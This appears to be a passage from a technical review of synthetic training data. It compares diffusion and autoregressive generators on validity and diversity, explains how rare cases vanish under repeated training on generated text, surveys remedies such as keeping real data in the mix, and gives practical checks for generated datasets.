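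Cai, Feng and colleagues (2026) provide a closer comparison in *TabDLM* because they fine-tuned the autoregressive Qwen2.5-7B and the diffusion model LLaDA on the same tables. In two artificial tables, a fixed rule determines a text field from the other fields, so a program can check whether each record follows the rule. The column and relation errors are averages over five ordinary tables.

| Measure | Qwen2.5-7B | LLaDA |
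|---|---|---|
| Formulas that match the other fields | 99.3% | 97.9% |
| Biographies that match the other fields | 98.5% | 97.6% |
| Column error | 6.3% | 5.3% |
| Error in relations between columns | 17.5% | 22.1% |

For a column of categories, the error is half the sum of the absolute differences between real and generated shares. If a column is split 50–50 and a model writes 95–5, the error is 45%. Both mode collapse and an excess of rare values raise this error, so it suits tables better than a plain diversity score. LLaDA's column error was much lower than the other model's on the Adult table (1.7% against 5.1%) but higher on Shoppers (13.6% against 8.8%), so neither model has a general advantage.

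How a model handles numbers mattered far more. Both models write a number as several tokens. TabDLM, which Cai and colleagues built on LLaDA, represents each number as a single token and generates it by continuous diffusion, but still uses masks for text and categories. It cut the average error in relations between columns from 22.1% to 2.7%. On three of the tables, going back to ordinary tokens for numbers raised that error from 2.5% to 23.0%.

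### Validity and diversity scored separately

Tests of molecule generation can score validity and diversity separately. Chemists can write a molecule as a string of characters with its own grammar, and a program can check whether the string describes a possible molecule. In *Simplex Diffusion Models*, Deschenaux, Galashov and colleagues (2026) generated such strings with both autoregressive and diffusion models. The models receive no prompt, so the diversity score compares repeated answers to what is effectively one request. A stricter score, quality, measures how many molecules look useful as drugs.

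| Model and sampler | Temperature | Valid | Diversity | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 0.7 | 96.4% | 0.883 | 64.0% |
| Masked diffusion, standard | 0.005 | 99.8% | 0.854 | 84.9% |
| Masked diffusion, surest tokens first | 0.01 | 99.8% | 0.819 | 92.8% |

The diffusion models' outputs were more valid and less diverse, the reverse of their usual reputation. A likely reason is that Deschenaux and colleagues chose the temperatures that gave each model the highest quality, which left the diffusion models sampling almost greedily. Committing the highest-confidence tokens first lowered diversity further, as it does in LLaDA. Two earlier models follow the same pattern. *GenMol* (2025), a diffusion model, reached 100% validity and a diversity of 0.818, compared with 94% and 0.879 for the autoregressive SAFE-GPT. GenMol's users can trade quality for diversity by changing the temperature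 and how randomly the model chooses which positions to fill.

A fairer test would adjust both models to the same validity and then compare their diversity. Deschenaux and colleagues did something similar for web text by matching the entropy of single tokens to that of real text. The autoregressive text was then much more predictable when measured with a separate model, with a perplexity of 9.0, against 16.9 for masked diffusion and 15.2 for real text. A lower perplexity here therefore does not necessarily mean better writing. The autoregressive model used 1,024 passes, compared with 64 for diffusion.

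Constrained decoding can make JSON validity nearly equal across models, which would leave diversity as the main difference to measure. *Continuous Diffusion Models Can Obey Formal Syntax* found that, on 70 JSON schemas, the diffusion model PLAID performed almost as well as GPT-2 models when a constraint enforced the format for both. Changes to the network can also help. In *Tabby*, Cromp, GNVV and colleagues (2025) gave a standard Transformer language model separate parameters for each column, and its output matched real data in quality on a set of nested JSON records.

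If a table contains no free text, a language model of either kind may be the wrong tool. *LLM-TabLogic* (2025) scores accuracy and diversity separately, and the best method overall was SMOTE, a 2002 technique that creates rows by interpolating between similar real ones. In Cai and colleagues' tests, the specialised table generator TabNAT had average errors of 0.8% for columns and 1.9% for the relations between them, far below those of fine-tuned Qwen or LLaDA.

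## What low diversity does to models trained on generated text

Developers generate datasets mainly to train other models, and low diversity in a dataset makes the trained model worse. Near-duplicates leave the dataset with fewer distinct examples than its size suggests. If unusual cases are missing, the trained model doesn't learn to handle them. A mistake that the generator makes every time also does more harm than scattered mistakes, because no other examples contradict it.

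### How rare cases disappear

Suppose 10% of real customer messages are complaints, and a single token settles whether a message is a complaint. A model that has learned this share perfectly but samples at temperature 0.8 writes complaints only 6% of the time. If a second model trains on that output, learns the new share perfectly and samples in the same way, complaints fall to 3%. A third model brings them down to 1.4%. Temperature $T$ raises the odds to the power $1/T$ in each generation, so after $n$ generations

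$$\text{odds}_n = (\text{odds}_0)^{1/T^n}$$

where $\text{odds}_0$ is 1 to 9. At temperature 1 the share would stay at 10% on average. Top-p sampling with $p = 0.9$ would remove complaints in the first generation, because the other token already has a probability of 90%.

Rare cases can also vanish by chance. A category that makes up 1% of a model's output is absent from 100 samples 37% of the time ($0.99^{100}$), and a model trained only on those samples has no examples of it to learn from. With 1,000 samples, the risk is about 1 in 23,000. If half of the 100 samples are near-duplicates of the other half, the risk rises from 37% to 61%.

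### Six generations of generated text

The best-known evidence of such losses is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, which described how the tails of the original distribution disappear. In *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023) measured how the variety of the text changes. They fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small autoregressive model, on human writing and had it generate a new dataset of the same size. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of OPT on the generated text alone, and repeated the process until they had six models.

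The table shows some of their scores, all on a scale from 0 to 100. The sentence structure score is the average difference between the grammatical structures of sentences.

| Task and measure | Human text | First model | Sixth model |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries, Distinct-3 | 81.1 | 68.5 | 49.2 |
| Scientific abstracts, Distinct-3 | 75.0 | 48.3 | 29.5 |
| Stories, Distinct-3 | 70.6 | 44.2 | 38.6 |
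| Stories, sentence structure | 4.84 | 4.23 | 1.96 |
| Stories, semantic diversity | 43.7 | 41.4 | 42.5 |

The first model was trained on human text, so generated data can't have caused the drop between the first two columns. For stories, that drop accounts for most of the total loss in Distinct-3. Training on generated text did more damage to sentence structure, while the range of subjects hardly changed.

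Sampling probably explains part of the decline. Guo and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9 for stories, and 0.3 and 0.1 for news summaries. With a top-p of 0.1, the program takes the most likely token whenever its probability is at least 10%, which is close to greedy decoding. Repeating this sampling for six generations compounds the loss of diversity, as in the complaints example. The experiment had no run that sampled from unaltered probabilities, so it can't separate the effect of sampling from that of imperfect learning.

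Guo and colleagues conclude that diversity falls faster on creative tasks. Their results for sentence structure support this, but phrase diversity fell more slowly on the more creative tasks. Between the first and sixth models, Distinct-3 fell by 13% for stories, 28% for summaries and 39% for abstracts. The stricter samplers used for summaries and abstracts may explain their larger drops.

Some common features became more common. Real abstracts in computational linguistics often include a link to data or code, and a sample abstract from the fifth model contains five links.

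Two variations on the story experiment tested possible remedies. Discarding the 20% of generated stories that a grammar model rated lowest worsened the loss of diversity, probably because such filters tend to keep ordinary sentences. Adding fresh human stories, which made up a fifth of each training set, helped only slightly.

### Keeping real data in the mix

In 2024, Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued in reply to the early collapse results that developers can avoid collapse by adding generated text to their real data instead of replacing the real data. *SynthSentry* (2026) lists this among the known remedies. The complaints example shows how much it helps when every model samples at temperature 0.8. The table gives the share of complaints in each model's training data. The first model trains on real data, of which 10% is complaints.

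| Training data | Second model | Third model | Fourth model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the previous model's text | 6.0% | 3.1% | 1.4% |
| Half real, half the previous model's text | 8.0% | 7.3% | 7.0% |
| All real and generated text so far, in equal batches | 8.0% | 6.8% | 6.1% |

When half the data is real, the share levels off at about 6.8%. When the developer keeps all the data, the share continues to fall because real data becomes a smaller part of the total, but it falls more and more slowly.

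Accumulation works better against random losses. Suppose all the models sample at temperature 1, and each new batch adds a random error with variance $v$ to the share of complaints. If every batch replaces the one before, the errors add up. If the developer keeps all $n$ batches, the newest makes up only $1/n$ of the data, so its error contributes $v/n^2$:

$$\text{replace: } nv \qquad\qquad \text{accumulate: } v\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{n^2}\right) < 1.65\,v$$

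The total error therefore stays small however many generations follow. Sharpening, however, shifts the model in the same direction every generation, and the shifts shrink only like $1/n$. The sum $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$ has no upper limit, so the bottom row of the table keeps falling. A developer who accumulates data still needs to sample without sharpening or keep the share of real data from dwindling.

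Researchers broadly agree that training successive generations of models only on generated data leads to collapse. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves this for Gaussian distributions and shows that the minimum error at first grows with the square of the number of generations. It also finds that including even 1% real data changes this result. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) likewise reports that a high enough share of real data keeps models stable.

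Researchers disagree about the effect of training on a mixture of real and generated text. *Context Collapse* (2026), a survey, describes a proof of "strong model collapse", in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving further. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) cites later work by Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), who argued that predictions of severe collapse depend on strong assumptions and that collapse may be milder in realistic training.

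Part of the dispute is about definitions. *Context Collapse* describes one account in which a collapsed model gets worse with each generation until it is useless. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses a much weaker definition, under which a model has collapsed if its error is significantly larger than it would be with the same amount of natural data. A model can count as collapsed under this definition and still be better than one trained on the limited natural data its developer has.

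*Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) includes a test on Wikipedia text in which 30%, 60% or 90% of the training data came from a small GPT-2 model. The mixtures always did worse than real text alone. Training on the generated text first and the real text afterwards reduced the harm, though low-quality generated text still hurt performance.

Studies that add generated text to a fixed supply of real text find benefits. *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) trained models on 100 million words, used those models to generate more text and added it to the original data. Training on the mixture improved text prediction and performance on a range of other tasks. In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026), a mixture of real and synthetic text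 also beat either one alone on language-understanding tasks unlike the training data.

*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) points out that developers often generate data once, from a stronger model, and train on it once. They risk a single drop like the first one in the complaints example, from 10% to 6%, rather than a collapse over many generations.

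Developers who collect text from the web have less control, because they don't know how much of it a model wrote. *SynthSentry* notes that the usual remedies require control of the training loop, knowledge of the generator or reliable labels. Racca, Valko and Sanyal (2026), in *Language Generation with Replay*, study a theoretical model in which a generator's past outputs reappear among its training examples. They find that data cleaning, watermarking and output filtering can prevent collapse in some versions of the problem but fail in others.

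### Quality and diversity in a training set

Havrilla, Dai and colleagues (2024) found in *Surveying the Effects of Quality, Diversity, and Complexity in Synthetic Data* that data quality matters most when a model faces tasks like those in its training data, while diversity matters most when the tasks are new. For example, a model trained on error-free arithmetic problems about shopping should do well on similar problems but may struggle with problems about speed and distance. Many methods for producing synthetic data select for quality alone, often at the expense of diversity.

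To study the effect of diversity by itself, researchers need datasets of equal quality. Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026), in *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, built several synthetic versions of GSM8K with different amounts of variety. They scored each one against a reference dataset:

$$\text{Fidelity} = e^{-N/\kappa} \qquad\qquad \text{Diversity} = e^{-(W - N)/\kappa}$$

The distances are between text embeddings. $N$ is the average distance from a generated text to the nearest reference text. $W$ is the average distance when the generated texts are matched to the whole reference set in the right proportions, using the matching that makes this average smallest. Dividing by $\kappa$, the average distance between two random reference texts, puts both scores on a common scale.

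Suppose half of the reference problems are about fractions and half about geometry, with a distance of 1 between the topics and 0 within them, so that $\kappa$ is 0.5. A dataset that consists only of perfect fraction problems has $N = 0$ and a fidelity of 1. But half of it must be moved a distance of 1 to cover geometry, so $W = 0.5$ and diversity is only 0.37. If 10% of the problems in the dataset are about geometry, diversity rises to 0.45.

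Wang and colleagues compared models fine-tuned on synthetic GSM8K datasets of similar fidelity. Models fine-tuned on the less diverse datasets answered fewer real GSM8K problems correctly. This is good evidence that low diversity can hurt a model even when each training example is sound, at least for math word problems.

*One Model Is Not a Crowd* (2026) prompted several language models with different aspects of a topic to generate varied social media comments. Quality filters kept more of these comments than of less varied sets. Classifiers trained on generated comments recognised emotions about as well as those trained on human-written ones, and often did better on the rarer emotions.

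The sampling method can affect which skills a model gains from generated text. *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* compared ordinary sampling with contrastive decoding, which favours tokens that a good model gives a higher probability than a bad model does. Training on the contrastive text helped more with reasoning, while training on ordinary samples helped more with the surface features of language.

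### Variety across thousands of requests

A program that generates a dataset often sends a model the same prompt hundreds of times, and the model has no record of its earlier answers. In *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, Lingo and Chhajer (2026) asked GPT-5-mini 200 times for a batch of five exam questions. In the last 50 batches, 34% of the questions were near-duplicates of questions from the first 50 batches.

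Their remedy gives the process a memory:

1. The model estimates how likely another model would be to suggest each idea, and the program discards ideas rated at 10% or more.
2. The program stores an embedding of every accepted idea and rejects new ones whose similarity to a stored idea exceeds 0.85.
3. Each new prompt lists recent ideas, overused themes and neglected categories. It also adds one of four instructions in rotation, such as inverting an assumption behind recent ideas.

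This cut the share of near-duplicates to zero, at a cost of about $0.50 per 1,000 ideas. That result was almost guaranteed, because the program uses the same 0.85 cut-off to reject duplicates and to measure them. Lingo and Chhajer repeated the measurement with a different embedding model for one of their three subjects, packaging ideas. They again found no near-duplicates, but by this measure ordinary prompting produced only 0.8%, so there was little to remove.

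They also trained classifiers to sort the generated items into categories, using the same number of categories for each method. The score is F1, which combines precision and recall.

| Subject | Ordinary prompting | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Packaging ideas | 17.1% | 19.3% |
| Writing prompts | 13.2% | 14.2% |
| Exam questions | 83.8% | 12.7% |

For exam questions, the method with memory left only 54 training examples, compared with 355. Loosening the cut-off to 0.90 raised the number to 164 and the score to 44.9%. But the test questions came from the same generated datasets as the training questions. Near-duplicates make such a test easier, so part of the 83.8% may reflect repetition. Only a test on real questions could show which dataset is more useful.

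The examples in the prompt also affect diversity. *Efficient Embedding-based Synthetic Data Generation for Complex Reasoning Tasks* (2026) explains that picking seed examples at random leads to too many outputs of the kinds the generator is already most likely to produce. It instead uses embeddings from the model that will train on the data to choose seeds that target that model's weaknesses.

### Sampling in proportion to a reward

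Another approach trains a separate planner to produce varied plans. In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Asthana, Ion and Collins Thompson (2026) generated tutoring conversations with a generative flow network (GFlowNet), which produces each object with a probability proportional to its reward. If three possible plans have rewards of 6, 3 and 1, ordinary reinforcement learning tends towards always choosing the first. A GFlowNet is trained to choose them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time.

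The network plans a conversation as a sequence of moves, such as giving a hint or expressing confusion. The reward is higher for plans that resemble real conversations. For a plan $x$ with moves $a_1, \dots, a_n$, training minimises

$$\left(\log Z + \sum_t \log P(a_t \mid a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}) - \log R(x)\right)^2$$

where $R(x)$ is the reward and $Z$ is a constant that the network learns. If this loss is zero for every plan, the probability of each plan is exactly $R(x)/Z$. A language model then writes one message for each move.

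Asthana and colleagues compared this with a planner trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the same reward, and with a language model that wrote whole conversations from a few examples. Fidelity is the share of generated conversations that fall close to typical real ones, and coverage is how much of the range of real conversations they span. The last two columns are F1 scores, from 0 to 1, for classifiers trained on each set and tested on real conversations. The classifiers predicted whether the student's confusion was resolved and whether the student had a breakthrough.

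| Training conversations | Fidelity | Coverage | Confusion resolved | Breakthrough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Language model alone | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.81 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| GFlowNet | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.72 |

Reinforcement learning produced realistic conversations, but nearly all were of one type, and they were useless for training. Always guessing the more common answer would score 0.37 and 0.41 on the first two questions. The GFlowNet used the same reward and network design as reinforcement learning, so its better results come from sampling in proportion to the reward. Comparing it with the language model alone is less fair, because the GFlowNet learned from 2,500 real conversations. On a third question, whether the conversation drifted off topic, training on any of the generated sets was not noticeably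 better than guessing.

The fidelity and coverage scores for both planners rely partly on the planned moves, and Asthana and colleagues did not check whether the written messages followed the plan. The classifier scores are therefore better evidence, although they also used the move labels.

### Learning from a diffusion model's own answers

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own samples, so it directly tests whether varied samples are better training material. A common method, group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), draws several answers to each problem and rewards the correct ones. It then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. If the answers to a problem are all right or all wrong, the model learns almost nothing from them.

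Suppose a model solves a problem 10% of the time. If it draws eight independent answers, the group contains both right and wrong answers 57% of the time. If the eight are copies of only two independent answers, the figure falls to 18%.

Jeon and colleagues compared left-to-right generation with their entropy-guided method, which starts each answer at the most uncertain position. They used both to generate training answers from diffusion models under three GRPO-style methods, with equal total computation. The table shows percentage accuracy after training, with left-to-right results first.

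| Training method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPG | 82.1 → 84.1 | 37.8 → 39.6 | 38.4 → 40.2 | 42.8 → 43.4 |
| JustGRPO | 81.1 → 83.2 | 36.8 → 38.2 | 37.8 → 39.0 | 44.0 → 44.6 |
| d2 | 81.7 → 85.3 | 37.2 → 38.8 | 37.2 → 38.4 | 43.6 → 44.2 |

The entropy-guided answers gave better results in all 12 comparisons, with gains of 2.0 to 3.6 points on GSM8K. Most of the other gains are small. On HumanEval they amount to two or three problems out of 164. Each score is the best from several points during training, which probably inflates the results for both methods. In the GSM8K training runs that Jeon and colleagues examined more closely, rewards varied more within each group, as expected if diversity explains the gains.

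Olausson and colleagues instead held training time fixed. They trained LLaDA for 72 hours on four graphics cards, using answers generated left to right, with a fixed confidence threshold, or with their threshold and a position temperature. The third method produced the most varied rewards. Because it commits several tokens per pass, it also completed about 44,000 training steps on GSM8K, compared with 21,000 for left-to-right generation.

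The resulting model was at least as accurate as the one trained on left-to-right answers. But the fixed threshold often did equally well without the added randomness, so speed may account for much of the benefit. The experiment by Jeon and colleagues is better evidence that diversity helps, because it gave both methods the same amount of computation.

### Does text written by diffusion train better models?

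Both reinforcement learning studies compare ways of sampling from a diffusion model, so they don't show whether a diffusion model's text is better training material than an autoregressive model's. No published study appears to have tested this for ordinary text by training identical models on text from each kind of generator and evaluating them on real data. Vicentino compared the output of two matched models but did not train models on it. The comparison of classifiers trained on TabSyn's and GReaT's tables comes closest, but TabSyn is not a language model.

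Results from image generation suggest that diffusion does not by itself prevent collapse. In *Multi-modal Synthetic Data Training and Model Collapse*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2025) repeatedly fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on its own images. The variety of its images fell four times as fast as when they fine-tuned it on real ones.

By contrast, after ten generations of training on its own captions, an image-captioning model used a larger vocabulary and wrote more varied captions, but they became less fluent and less grammatical. Rising diversity can therefore also be a symptom of collapse. Hu and colleagues also found that using more computation to generate each sample slowed the decline in both models.

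For text, the sampler is likely to matter more than the kind of model. If complaints differ from ordinary messages at two positions, and either position is enough to tell them apart, low-confidence remasking cuts the share of complaints from 10% to 1% even at temperature 1. This is a larger drop than the autoregressive model had at temperature 0.8. A fair experiment would therefore sample from both models' unaltered probabilities and use enough passes to keep format errors rare in the diffusion model's text.

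### Checking a generated dataset

A data producer should measure validity before discarding any records. If a program throws away every record that doesn't parse, the final dataset is 100% valid whether the generator failed on 1% or 40% of attempts. Failures may also be more common among unusual records, such as those with long names or missing values, so the rejected records are worth inspecting. Comparing the mix of categories before and after each filter shows whether it removes rare cases along with bad ones.

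Checking coverage requires a list of the cases that matter and their expected shares, because overall diversity scores won't reveal that one category is missing. A small sample won't reliably reveal it either, because a category that makes up 1% of the data still has a 5% chance of being absent from 300 records. It is safer to request important but rare cases explicitly and set their shares by hand.

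Some real records are very similar to each other, so the share of near-duplicates in a generated set is easiest to judge by comparing it with the share in a real set of the same size. A producer who has already filtered by similarity should measure similarity among the remaining records with a different embedding model, to avoid the circular result in the exam-question experiment. Duplicates also need to stay on the same side of any split between training and test data.

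Copying from the source data has to be measured separately. Asthana and colleagues count a generated conversation as authentic if it is farther from the nearest real training conversation than that conversation is from its own nearest real neighbour. They found that 85% of the GFlowNet's conversations were authentic, compared with 70% of held-back real conversations. The language model alone scored 96%, but largely because its conversations were so unlike real ones, so the score for held-back real data is a better target than 100%. A generated conversation can pass this test and still reveal a person's details, because the test only detects near-copies of whole conversations.

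The most direct check is to train a small model on the generated data and test it on real records that were not used to generate that data. Accuracy should be reported for each category, because a model that misclassifies every complaint can still be right 90% of the time if complaints make up 10% of the records.
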